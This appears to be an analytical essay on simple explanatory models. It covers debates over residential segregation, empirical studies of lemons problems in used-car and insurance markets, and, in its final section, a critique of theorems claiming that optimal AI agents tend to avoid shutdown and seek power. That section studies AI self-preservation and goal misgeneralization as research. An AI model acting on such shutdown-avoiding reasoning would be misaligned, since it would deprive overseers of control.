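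The evidence on preferences may well imply that enforcement would have a slow effect, but it doesn't show that discrimination has a small one, because preferences and discrimination can both cause segregation in the same city. To show that, Clark needed evidence about discrimination itself. He offered two surveys in which about 7% of black respondents in Kansas City and 6% in Little Rock said that a private individual had refused them a home because of their race. Galster was wrong to object that the surveys covered only discrimination by government, since Clark's table lists private discrimination separately. His other objection is much stronger. When an agent politely says that nothing is available, the applicant can't know that a white caller would have got a different answer.

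Clark also criticized the government audit for running too few tests in each city to give reliable results for that city. Galster replied that the results were statistically significant in 34 of the 40 areas for rentals and in 19 for sales. The national result did not depend on the individual cities anyway, so Clark's criticism was little reason to think discrimination was rare.

Clark and Galster also disagreed about how much each cause contributed to segregation. Clark attributed 49% to 70% of the separation in Atlanta to income and the location of jobs. He attributed 60% to 90% to preferences, based on simulations for lawsuits in Atlanta and Kansas City. These shares add up to at least 109%, even without counting discrimination. Galster cited a simulation by Raymond Struyk and Margery Turner in which segregation fell by only 12% to 13% after whites stopped caring about their neighbors'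 race.

Galster gave good reasons to distrust Clark's figures. Both Atlanta simulations were unpublished exhibits for the defense in a court case. The one for preferences moved black households to the neighborhoods they preferred and then let whites move away, but it gave black families who wanted mixed neighborhoods no chance to follow. However, much of the gap between 60–90% and 12–13% could remain even if both simulations were perfect. That is because Clark's figures describe how segregated a city would be if only one cause were at work, while Struyk and Turner's describe how much less segregated it would be without that cause.

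Suppose a city's dissimilarity index is 80, but would be 72 with exclusion alone, 68 with preferences alone, and zero with neither.

| Cause | Index with this cause alone | Share by Clark's method | Index without this cause | Share by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 72 | 90% | 68 | 15% |
| Preferences | 68 | 85% | 72 | 10% |

The shares add up to 175% by Clark's method and to 25% by the other. Both sets are valid, because either cause could produce most of the segregation without the other, so removing just one changes little. Clark and Fossett acknowledge in a footnote that a factor can have a large effect when it acts alone, while removing it from a system in which other factors are active usually has a small effect.

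In this city, Clark would be right that ending exclusion would leave much segregation, with an index of 68. He would be wrong that exclusion had no noticeable effect, since exclusion alone would be enough to divide the city. Galster would be right to call discrimination a significant cause, but too optimistic in expecting "sizeable payoffs in desegregation" from better enforcement alone. An official who wanted an integrated city would have to deal with both causes, which she couldn't see from a single percentage for each.

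Some evidence distinguishes between the possible explanations. Galster had estimated in 1977 what different households would pay for particular homes, and found that middle-class black families would have outbid poorer whites for houses in white areas close to black ones, yet they weren't buying those houses. A preference for black neighbors can't explain this, because the estimates already accounted for what the families thought of the neighborhood. Galster concluded that poor information or discrimination must have stopped them, and the evidence from Detroit makes poor information less likely.

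In *Understanding residential segregation in American cities*, his reply to Galster, Clark accepts that private discrimination has not disappeared but says it can't be "a total and unambiguous explanation" of the pattern. Galster hadn't claimed that it was, and had written that incomes, preferences and other market forces were also significant contributors. By the end, the two were arguing mainly about whether discrimination still mattered, and Galster had the better evidence on that point.

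### Preferences in the Supreme Court

The cause of segregation mattered legally, because American courts could order a school district to correct segregation that officials had caused, but not segregation that came from private choices. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Freeman v. Pitts* (1992) concerned DeKalb County, a suburban area next to Atlanta whose schools had been under court supervision since 1969. The share of students who were black had risen from about 6% to 47% by 1986, and many schools were mostly black or mostly white. Schlanger (1993) reports in *Freeman v. Pitts, 112 S. Ct. 1430 (1992)* that the district argued it had not caused the residential segregation and had no constitutional duty to counter its effects.

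The Court ruled that a judge could give up supervision in stages, before a district had met every requirement. In his opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy mentioned evidence that whites prefer neighborhoods that are 80% white, while blacks prefer an even mix, and that racially stable neighborhoods are therefore unlikely to emerge. He added that resegregation resulting from private choices has no constitutional implications. Kennedy did not mention Schelling in this passage, but he reasoned, as Clark and others had from surveys, that incompatible preferences make mixed neighborhoods unstable.

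That reasoning could show only that DeKalb's neighborhoods might have separated without the school board's help, not that they did. Amsterdam, in *Toward the Resegregation of Southern Schools*, explains that the case depended partly on whether school officials were responsible for the segregation that developed as African Americans rapidly settled in the area. For example, a board might influence where families buy homes by choosing where to build new schools.

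How much a merely possible cause matters in such a case depends on who has the burden of proof. If the families suing have to prove that the board caused the segregation, a believable alternative may be enough to defeat them. In *Freeman*, the district had to show that the imbalance did not come from its earlier violation, so a possible alternative should not have been enough. But the lower court had migration figures to consider as well as preferences. Between 1975 and 1980, about 64,000 black people moved into the southern part of the county and about 37,000 whites left it. These figures show that a huge migration took place, but not why so few of the newcomers settled in the north of the county.

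Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed with the result, wrote that public and private actions had both produced the imbalance in schools and that one could only guess what would have happened without one of them. The disagreement between Clark and Galster supports this view. Scalia thought courts should therefore soon stop presuming that old violations still had effects. One could equally conclude that the uncertainty should count against a district that had once segregated its schools by law, and studies of preferences cannot settle which conclusion is fair.

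### Did the checkerboard change policy in Chicago?

Edmonds and Gershenson (2013) claim in *Modelling Complexity for Policy* that the model influenced local policies in Chicago, leading them away from a focus on prejudice as a cause of the city's extreme segregation. They name no policy, official or date, and cite no source. Clark and Fossett describe the model's influence in some detail but don't mention Chicago's government. They say researchers rarely cited the model until the 1980s and 1990s, when it became important in the debate over the causes of segregation. Without a document from the city, there is no good reason to repeat the claim about Chicago.

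If Chicago's officials did pay less attention to prejudice because of Schelling's model, that would reflect poorly on the model. Edmonds and Gershenson themselves call the checkerboard a counterexample that is not based on data, and they warn against using such models to make forecasts or explain what people observe. The officials would have needed evidence that prejudice was unimportant in Chicago.

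Schelling can't fairly be blamed for such uses, because he never ruled out organized exclusion or economic sorting. Clark and Fossett similarly defend the study of preferences, arguing that preferences can matter even when other causes do too. But if preferences and discrimination can operate together, using the model to show that preferences are powerful provides no evidence that discrimination is weak.

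## What studies of real markets found

Economists can't directly observe what a seller knows and a buyer doesn't, so they test for adverse selection by looking for its effects. The goods that owners sell should be worse than the ones they keep, and people who buy more insurance should make more claims than people who buy less. Both comparisons have to allow for whatever the less informed side can see. A difference in repairs between trucks of the same age and mileage might be evidence of hidden knowledge, but a difference between a 15-year-old truck and a three-year-old one is not, because any buyer can find out a truck's age and offer less for an older one.

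### Used trucks and cars

In 1982, the economist Eric Bond compared American pickup trucks that their owners had bought used with ones bought new. If people keep good trucks and sell bad ones, the trucks bought used should need more major engine repairs. After adjusting for age and mileage, Bond found no significant difference, and he concluded that reputation and other market forces had prevented a lemons problem. Michael Pratt and George Hoffer objected in 1984. They compared trucks bought used in the previous year with all others and found more repairs among the recently traded ones, but they did not adjust for age and mileage. When Bond repeated their test, he found a difference only among trucks more than ten years old.

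In *Product Quality and Information in the Used Car Market*, a staff report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Lacko (1986) pointed out two possible explanations for Bond's first result. Either remedies such as reputation were working, or owners knew no more about their trucks than buyers did, so there was nothing to remedy. To find out which was true of cars, Lacko compared different kinds of seller. A stranger who advertises one car in a newspaper has no reputation to protect, while someone who sells a bad car to a friend or relative has to face the buyer afterward. If owners have private knowledge, cars bought through ads should therefore be worse than cars bought from friends; otherwise, the seller's identity should make little difference.

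Lacko used a telephone survey from the winter of 1979–80 of people who had bought a used car in the previous twelve months. For cars up to seven years old, he found no significant difference in quality between ads and friends. For cars aged eight to fifteen years, the difference was large:

| Seller | Cars | Repaired since purchase | Average repair spending | Buyer's rating of condition, out of 10 |
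|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, through an ad | 58 | 62% | $265 | 5.5 |
| Friend or relative | 115 | 37% | $80 | 6.6 |
| Dealer in new and used cars | 30 | 37% | $65 | 6.9 |
| Dealer in used cars only | 38 | 47% | $153 | 6.3 |

The gap between cars bought through ads and cars bought from friends remained when Lacko adjusted for mileage, model and other features. Older cars from dealers who also sold new cars were about as good as those from friends, which suggests that a reputation can solve the problem, though he had data on only 30 of these dealers' older cars. He found no lemons problem among newer cars, and concluded that neither buyers nor sellers could judge their condition. In Akerlof's model, equal ignorance doesn't stop trade, so the model predicts this result.

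Another possible explanation for the older cars is that people who can do their own repairs knowingly buy bad cars cheaply. A seller can find such a buyer more easily through an ad than among friends. Lacko meant to rule this out by checking whether prices reflected condition, since a buyer who knows about a fault will pay less. But he lacked the data to do this for cars more than seven years old, the ones where he found the difference.

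Emons and Sheldon (2002), in *The Market for Used Cars*, raise the same objection to simple comparisons of quality, so they tested sellers and buyers separately. They studied cars from 1985 in the Swiss canton of Basel-City, where every car had to pass a safety inspection every three years and some had to pass another when sold. Their estimates imply that a car with average mileage had a 24% chance of a defect at a routine inspection. The chance was 44% if the owner was selling the car privately and 16% if a dealer was. (They describe the result for private sales as a 27% higher chance of a defect, but by their own estimates 27% is the reduction in the chance of having no defect.) Dealers' cars probably did better because dealers repaired them before inspection.

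Private owners were therefore selling worse cars than average. But they had to repair any defects the inspectors found before the car could pass, so buyers didn't get those defects. To test whether buyers were uncertain about the remaining ones, Emons and Sheldon looked at how soon people resold the used cars they had bought. Someone who discovers a hidden fault will often get rid of the car early, and after a while there are few faults left to discover. As Emons and Sheldon expected, the chance of a resale fell the longer a buyer had owned the car. Some people like to change cars often, which could produce a similar pattern, and they tried to allow for this in one of their models. They concluded that the lemons problem was real but not widespread.

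### A minute and a half at the auction

Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, looked for signs of hidden quality in prices. His idea is that a buyer should ask why the seller is selling, which he illustrates with apples. Someone with more apples than he wants will sell some good ones, while someone with too few will sell only the bad ones.

Car dealers sell to one another at wholesale auctions. At the auction Genesove visited in 1989, bidders could look at a car's exterior beforehand but not open its doors or hood. The hood went up only when the car reached the auctioneer, and the car left about a minute and a half later. The seller had often kept the car on his lot for some time and might have serviced it for its previous owner.

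Dealers with a new-car franchise accept many older cars as trade-ins and don't want to keep them all. In a survey, they reported selling an average of 55% of the 1984 models they received to other dealers, compared with 28% for dealers who sold only used cars. For 1987 and 1988 models, the two groups sold about equal shares to other dealers. Genesove therefore predicted no price difference between the groups for the newest models, but higher prices for franchise dealers' older models, because more of those were surplus rather than rejects.

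Among 893 cars, the franchise dealers' 1984 models did sell for about $400, or 17%, more than comparable ones from other dealers, and there was no significant difference for 1987 and 1988 models. But he had also expected a premium for 1985 models, since franchise dealers sold 43% of theirs and other dealers 27%, and he found none. When he tested the 1984 and 1985 models together, there was about an 11% chance of getting a result at least this favorable without any adverse selection (*p* = 0.11), and he called his evidence weak.

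Genesove suggested that sellers may know much more than buyers only when the car is older, as Bond and Lacko had found. The explanation is plausible, but he offered it after the prediction for 1985 had failed. He proposed comparing different regions as a better test.

Economists have also used sellers' reasons for selling to study other trades, with two results that fit the apple story. Emons and Sheldon describe a study of auctions of young racehorses, in which breeders who took all their horses to auction got higher prices than those who also raced some themselves and may have kept the best. In another study, cherry growers who didn't sort their fruit got more for it in the market for small cherries than growers who had already picked out the big ones.

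### How much a nearly new car loses

A car's price can fall quickly because buyers suspect a hidden fault or because the car wears out quickly. Lizzeri and Hendel (1999), in *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets*, found a way to distinguish these explanations by how many cars are sold. If one brand is less reliable and only the owners know which cars are bad, its used price should fall steeply and few owners should sell, because those with good cars won't accept the price. If the brand just deteriorates faster and everybody knows it, its price should also fall steeply, but more of its cars should be for sale, because owners who want a better car have more reason to replace theirs.

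In the same model, the used market never shuts down completely, because some people value having a new car so much that they will sell a good used one even at a low price. This result is more realistic than Akerlof's, and it answers Sugden's objection that nearly new cars do sell in real life.

Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Durables and lemons*, estimate the size of the effect using official Danish records of car ownership, income and wealth from 1992 to 2009, when more than 90% of used car sales went through dealers. In their account, a household knows how good its car is, but the dealer who buys it doesn't and pays for average quality. They estimate that the resulting loss, which they call the lemons penalty, is 12% of the original price if the owner sells after one year and 6% after two.

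An owner who sold a 200,000-kroner car after a year would lose 38,000 kroner to ordinary depreciation and another 24,000 to the penalty for hidden quality, so the penalty would account for about two-fifths of the first year's loss. Blundell and colleagues find a large penalty even when their model allows for the joy of owning a new car.

However, they never observed the condition of any car. They inferred the penalty from how long people keep their cars, so the estimate depends on their model of why people sell. They did check the model against how often households sell their car and buy a cheaper one when their income falls. A version with no hidden information and a fixed cost of selling predicts that this happens much more often than it does in the Danish records. The version with hidden information fits better.

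One reason the Danish market doesn't collapse is that some households sell because they need cash, a motive missing from Akerlof's model. A family that sells after someone loses a job may be selling a good car, and such sales raise the average quality of the cars dealers receive. Blundell and colleagues estimate that the penalty shrinks when incomes become less certain or credit is harder to get.

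Other studies found less adverse selection. According to Blundell and colleagues, a 2011 study of Chevrolet Corvettes in eBay auctions found no evidence of it. Most online bidders can't see the car in person, but Lewis (2007), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Seller Disclosure*, argues that online markets can work because sellers disclose what they know. If one seller posts a photograph of every scratch, bidders have reason to wonder about a car with no photographs. Lewis found that sellers on eBay Motors choose what to disclose. If he is right, sellers do know things that bidders don't, but they disclose much of it before the auction ends.

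### The correlation test in insurance

An insurer doesn't see a driver's habits, just as a used-car buyer doesn't see a worn gearbox. If drivers who know they are risky buy more cover, then among drivers the insurer considers equally risky, those with more cover should have more accidents. Economists call the check for this pattern the correlation test.

A positive correlation can also come from moral hazard. Suppose 1,000 drivers buy full cover and 1,000 buy only the legal minimum, and the first group has 160 accidents in a year while the second has 140. Either of these could be the reason:

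| | Full cover | Minimum cover |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse selection | 600 risky drivers and 400 safe ones | 400 risky drivers and 600 safe ones |
| Accidents, at 20% for risky and 10% for safe drivers | 120 + 40 = 160 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| Moral hazard | 1,000 identical drivers, less careful because of their cover | 1,000 identical drivers |
| Accidents, at 16% with full cover and 14% without | 160 | 140 |

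The insurer's records would be the same under adverse selection and moral hazard, but the remedies differ. Compulsory full cover would keep safe drivers in the pool, but it would make moral hazard worse by giving everyone a reason to be less careful.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the price while keeping the policy the same. If the price of full cover rises and safe drivers are the first to give it up, the accident rate among the remaining buyers will rise above 16%. If cover only makes people careless, the rate will stay at 16%, because the remaining buyers' policy hasn't changed. Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Mark Cullen (2010) used this method on the health plans of a large American employer whose divisions charged different prices. They found adverse selection, but it did little economic harm.

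Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié (2000) applied the correlation test to young French drivers, who could choose between the compulsory minimum and comprehensive cover. They used what the insurer knew about each driver to predict who would buy comprehensive cover and who would cause an accident. Then they checked whether drivers who bought more cover than predicted also had more accidents than predicted. They found no correlation, which is evidence against moral hazard as well as adverse selection, since either would normally have produced one.

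They had chosen beginners because insurers adjust experienced drivers' premiums according to past accidents, which makes the data hard to interpret. But beginners have hardly driven, so they may also be the people least likely to know more than the insurer. Alma Cohen (2005) found support for this in Israel. Customers with more cover had more accidents than others if they had several years of driving experience, but not if they were new drivers. The French result therefore may not apply to experienced drivers, just as Lacko's result for three-year-old cars doesn't apply to ten-year-old ones.

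Amy Finkelstein and James Poterba (2004) studied annuities, which pay an income until the buyer dies, so buyers who live longer cost the insurer more. In the records of a large British insurer, they found that buyers whose payments increased over time lived longer than other buyers. Buyers who chose a guarantee that their estate would receive payments for some years if they died early tended to die sooner. Both groups chose terms that suited how long they would live. Moral hazard is a much less likely explanation for this pattern than it is in car insurance, since few people would live longer because their annuity payments will rise.

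They found much less evidence that longer-lived people bought larger annuities. Customers were using their private knowledge to choose the type of policy instead, so an economist who measured only the amount of cover would have concluded that this market had little adverse selection.

### Careful people who buy more cover

The correlation test can also miss private knowledge when people differ in how much they dislike risk. Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry (2006) studied insurance for long-term care, which pays for nursing homes. They used a survey that asked older Americans to estimate their chances of entering a nursing home within five years. These estimates helped predict who entered one, even after Finkelstein and McGarry allowed for what insurers knew about each person. People who gave higher estimates were also more likely to have insurance. Yet the insured as a group were no more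 likely to enter a nursing home than the uninsured.

The correlation test missed some buyers' private knowledge of their risk because other people bought insurance out of caution. For example, people who always wore seat belts and kept up with preventive health care were more likely to be insured and less likely to need a nursing home. Suppose half the buyers have a 30% chance of needing care and know it, while the other half are cautious people with a 10% chance. If the average for non-buyers is 20%, the same as for buyers, the test finds no link between insurance and risk, even though half the buyers are using private knowledge against the insurer.

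Cautious buyers can help an insurer break even, much as Danish families who need cash help car dealers. But Finkelstein and McGarry warn that a zero correlation between risk and coverage doesn't mean the market is efficient. If the insurer charges everyone for the average 20% risk, a moderately cautious person with a 10% risk may find the policy too expensive, even though he would have paid a price based on his own risk.

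### A plan that disappeared and applicants nobody will insure

David Cutler and Sarah Reber (1998) observed something close to Akerlof's sequence of rising prices and departing customers. Harvard University had paid more toward its employees' expensive health plans than toward their cheaper ones. In the mid-1990s, it began paying the same amount for every plan, so employees who wanted the most generous plan had to pay the full difference in price. Younger and healthier employees switched to cheaper plans, and the average cost of insuring those who stayed rose. The plan's price then rose, more people left, and within a few years Harvard discontinued it.

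Only one plan collapsed, and its members could join another. Cutler and Reber estimated the resulting loss at 2% to 4% of health spending, and competition between the plans had meanwhile lowered their prices. It's also unclear how much private knowledge contributed to the collapse. Harvard knew its employees' ages but charged everyone the same price for a given plan, so younger employees would have had a reason to leave the plan that collapsed even if the university had known as much about their health as they did. The process in Akerlof's model requires only that the price not depend on quality, which can result from ignorance or from an employer's rules.

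Nathaniel Hendren (2013) looked for private knowledge where no trade was taking place. American insurers refuse to sell long-term care, disability or life insurance to people with certain medical conditions, whatever premium they offer to pay. This is puzzling, because high risk alone should only raise the price. Hendren used the insurers' guidelines to identify survey respondents they would reject. He then tested how much these people's own estimates of their risks, such as the risk of entering a nursing home, added to what an insurer could predict from their age and medical history.

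In all three markets, people insurers would reject had significant private knowledge, and generally more than those they would accept. This may be because healthy people have similar prospects, while people who have had a stroke may face very different futures and have a good idea of their own. Hendren estimated that rejected applicants would have had to pay a markup of roughly 40% to 80%, depending on the market, to cover the cost of the higher-risk people who would buy the same policy, and he judged that few would pay that much.

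This is the best evidence of a complete collapse like the one in Akerlof's main example, and it concerns the kind of case he had in mind when he discussed people over 65. It is indirect, because nobody offered these people a policy to see who would buy it. Insurers might also reject a small group because pricing insurance for them would cost too much, but that doesn't explain why the rejected groups have more private knowledge than the others.

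Hendren's result also points to a weakness in the correlation test. Economists can run the test only where insurers sell policies, and insurers tend to sell them where customers' private knowledge is limited enough for insurers to make money. Studying only existing policies would therefore tend to underestimate adverse selection.

### Can a healthy market count against the theory?

If guarantees, dealers and inspections usually make up for what buyers don't know, economists will find good cars selling at fair prices. Sugden's objection implies that no observation could refute Akerlof's theory if a defender may credit these remedies whenever a market works well and count every market that works badly as support.

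Bond attributed the good condition of newer used trucks to market forces that he hadn't measured. Lacko found that for newer cars there was probably no hidden knowledge for such forces to overcome. Trucks may differ from cars, but without measurements of those forces, Bond's explanation is only a guess.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides which remedies exist. Michael Lynch, Ross Miller, Charles Plott and Russell Porter (1986) set up small markets in which sellers could deliver an ordinary product or a better one that cost more to make. Buyers valued the improvement at more than its extra cost, but they learned which product they had received only after paying. When sellers were anonymous and could promise nothing, they delivered mostly the ordinary product. When the experimenters enforced honest advertising or warranties, sellers switched to the better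 one. Telling buyers who the sellers were, so that sellers could build a reputation, helped only sometimes.

The experiment shows that people behave this way under the right conditions, and that particular remedies change the outcome. But its sellers chose what quality to deliver, whereas the owners in Akerlof's main model already have a good or bad car and choose whether to sell it. The experiment is therefore closer to his discussion of dishonest traders, and we can't tell from it how common such conditions are outside the laboratory.

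In real markets, researchers can make the theory risk refutation by saying in advance where the remedies are weak. Genesove lists four conditions that a market must meet before one should expect adverse selection:

- One side can judge quality better than the other at the time of sale.
- Both sides care about quality.
- The better-informed side doesn't set the price, since an asking price could reveal what it knows.
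- Warranties, reputation and similar arrangements don't remove all the uncertainty.

Before looking for the effect, he checked whether these conditions held at his auction. Sellers gave no warranties, and buyers had only an hour to complain. The arbitrator would cancel a sale if the brakes failed, for example, but not for a faulty transmission or steering. Genesove also cites Judith Grieve's comparison of two Chicago auctions five miles apart, where prices were 3% higher at the one whose arbitrator accepted more kinds of complaint. Grieve's result suggests that the narrower rules left buyers worried about defects, but it doesn't show that sellers knew about them, because buyers would value the right to return a faulty car even if sellers were unaware of its faults.

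Lacko's comparison of cars bought through ads with cars bought from friends is a better test of private knowledge, because a friend's honesty matters only if he knows something the buyer doesn't. It also comes close to the conditions in the hypothesis that Sugden later tried to write for Akerlof, in which sellers know more than buyers and nothing counteracts this. If the older cars bought through ads had been as good as those bought from friends, that would have been strong evidence against Akerlof's account of that market. A defender couldn't have explained the result by reputation or warranties, because a stranger selling one car has practically neither. The older cars bought through ads were in fact worse, as Akerlof's account predicts, although the doubt about buyers who do their own repairs still applies.

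Lacko also studied a Wisconsin law that required dealers to disclose known defects. The cars sold by dealers there were no better than those sold by dealers elsewhere. One possible reason, for newer cars, is that dealers knew of few hidden defects. Another is that dealers generally handed over the disclosure form while the customer was signing the contract, when it was too late to affect most decisions. A legislator relying on Akerlof's model alone would have expected the law to help.

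Economists have had more success with such tests than researchers have had with Schelling's mild preferences. They can compare owners who know a lot with owners who know little, or sellers with and without a reputation, and the model implies which group should trade worse goods. Researchers can't tell how strong residents' preferences were by observing departures from a census tract. Economists also said which markets should be free of the problem, and found several that were. A regulator can therefore test whether hidden knowledge is harming a particular market, although the result may differ between three-year-old and ten-year-old cars.

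## Power-seeking theorems judged as how-possibly models

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have also drawn conclusions from very simple invented worlds. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012, and philosophers now call the idea instrumental convergence. Both arguments were informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) proves several theorems that seem to support part of the idea. Its mathematical world is as simple as Schelling's board, so it raises the same questions about what we can learn from it.

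### One way to stop and three ways to go on

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program, called the agent, is in one of a finite number of states, and in each state it takes an action that leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth one step later compared with now.

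Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a junction, where it picks one of three end states and stays there forever. Shutdown is a fourth end state with its own reward, since a goal can also rank the world in which the agent is off. Suppose also that the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and that the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an optimal policy avoids shutdown with a probability of 75%, even though nobody has built in a reward for survival.

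Counting gives the same figure. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 10, there are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. The 10 goes to shutdown in six of these and to another end state in the remaining 18.

The result depends on the assumption about the long run. Suppose instead that later rewards are discounted by a factor *γ* per step, that the junction gives no reward, and that the end rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Shutdown then starts giving its reward one step earlier than the other end states, and the probability that an optimal policy avoids shutdown falls to 0.75 × *γ*, or 45% when *γ* is 0.6.

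### The general theorem

Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on the distribution from which rewards are drawn, so they consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. In their sense, "most" reward functions favor one outcome over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favor the first outcome as favor the second.

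Their main theorem is about an agent that maximizes average reward. It compares two sets of long-run outcomes, where an outcome is an end state or a pattern of states that the agent can keep repeating. For most reward functions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in the first set as in the second if two conditions hold:

- The first set contains a copy of the second. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every outcome in the second set into one in the first.
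- Neither set shares a state with any outcome outside the two sets that could be uniquely best for some reward function.

A corollary covers shutdown. If there are several states in which the agent could stay forever, optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one. The agent may still pass through an ordinary state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room without staying there. But it can't leave the shutdown state, so a policy that doesn't end there must never enter it. Another theorem applies at every discount rate, but the paper describes the symmetry it needs as hard to satisfy.

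They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of the best reward the agent can get from that state onward, adjusted for discounting. If the end rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

An action that seeks more power in this sense can be optimal less often. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a case where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen because power is an average, which a few very good results can raise. If one action is worth 10 under one goal in three and nothing under the other two, while another is always worth 1, the first has the higher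 average but the second is better for two goals out of three.

### A belief that people did hold

The worked example refutes the claim that a system will avoid shutdown only if somebody has built it to value survival. Identifiable people held this claim or came close to it, which is more than Grüne-Yanoff showed for the belief that segregation requires racist preferences. Turner and colleagues cite several researchers who thought that worries about power-seeking came from attributing human traits to machines, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that AI had never needed to evolve and so had not developed a survival instinct. They may be right that AI has no such instinct, but the agent in the example avoids shutdown without one.

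However, one reward function is enough for this refutation, just as one consistent market was enough for Akerlof's. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the point with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The theorem adds a claim about most reward functions, which goes beyond a how-possibly explanation. Schelling showed that mild preferences could divide a board, but he didn't say how often they divide cities. The phrase "tend to" in the title of the 2019 paper suggests an answer about how often power-seeking occurs.

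The result is mathematically proven as a claim about possibility. Whether it could happen with a real computer program depends on facts outside the theorem. Training would have to be able to produce a system that pursues a goal in new situations, and the system would have to be able to foresee and prevent a shutdown. Nothing known in 2019 ruled this out, so it was epistemically possible. Turner and colleagues presented their work as a first step and expected others to extend it from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn.

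### Which assumption does the work?

The theorems assume a finite list of states and an agent that sees its surroundings completely and chooses perfectly. Like the grid in Schelling's model, these assumptions make the proof possible, and one hopes that the result doesn't depend on them. The result does depend on two other assumptions, that shutdown is a single state while staying on leads to many, and that every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

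The first of these is easy to test in the worked example. Suppose the programmers replace the single shutdown state with nine different sleeping states, all harmless and permanent. If the rewards of all twelve end states are drawn independently, the probability that the agent avoids sleep falls to 25%, because nine of the twelve are sleeping states. If the nine sleeping states always have the same reward, the probability returns to 75%. The probability therefore depends on how finely we divide each branch and on whether the agent's goal distinguishes between the parts.

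The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he uses an example like the nine sleeping states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does nothing but count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favor Dreamland. If real agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. If real agents would instead recognize that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to their behavior, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

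A defender could answer that the difference between the two branches is real, because goals usually concern the world outside the machine, and an agent that stays on can affect that world in more ways than one that is asleep. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what goals AI systems are likely to have, and it needs evidence that counting states can't provide.

Thorstad also objects to counting all rearrangements equally. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In three-quarters of the rearrangements of these numbers, a crime has the highest value, as in the worked example. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

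This objection is right about the step from counting to probability. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They wrote that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking under their conditions. But they noted that we do have such information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may still be hard to find one without bad effects. Developers might make mistakes more often than Thorstad's parents did, but one has to study training to find out how often.

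Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that capable systems will reliably learn good values. As part of his evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no. This is evidence that the model can answer an ethical question correctly, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it were pursuing a task and could use harmful methods to finish it.

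### Other decision rules

Real agents are rarely optimal, so a natural check is to drop the assumption that they are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) did this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replacing optimality with a property they call retargetability. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, and if he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. If he values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, he chooses death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry sends him to the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple sends him to the apple. Every set of values for which he chooses death therefore gives two sets for which he survives.

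A decision rule is retargetable if one can redirect its choices in this way by changing its settings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that when there are *n* suitable ways to redirect a rule from one set of outcomes to another, and they never lead to the same settings, at least *n* times as many settings favor the second set as favor the first. This also answers a question that the 2019 paper had left open, whether more ways of rearranging the rewards make the tendency stronger. Here are some of the rules they consider for Pac-Man:

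| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the outcome with the highest value | Survives for two-thirds of the rearrangements |
| Choose an outcome at random | Survives two-thirds of the time |
| Take a number from 1 to 6, and choose death only if it is 1 | Survives for five of the six numbers |
| Always choose death | Never survives, and is not retargetable |

The result therefore doesn't require perfect choices, but the second row suggests that it has become less interesting. A program that picks an outcome at random usually survives because two of the three outcomes involve survival. It wouldn't resist being switched off, so calling its behavior power-seeking is misleading. The original result was worrying because the agent stays on in order to achieve something, and Turner and Tadepalli lost that feature by widening the class of decision rules.

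The last row matters for a different reason. If a training method made systems accept shutdown whatever other task they received, developers could not redirect it away from shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. But a company can want a system that will do any office job and stop when told to, and the theorem doesn't show that these wishes conflict.

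In a footnote, the two also caution that a reward function may not describe a trained system's goals. They cite an argument by Turner that rewards change a program during training without ensuring that it pursues reward afterward. If he is right, we may learn little about a system trained with a certain reward from a theorem about the best way to earn that reward.

### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to close this gap by proving a theorem, without training any system. They assume that an agent learns some goal during training, and they consider every goal that would have led to the same behavior on the training data. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a game in which other researchers had rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. That training was consistent with both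 the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

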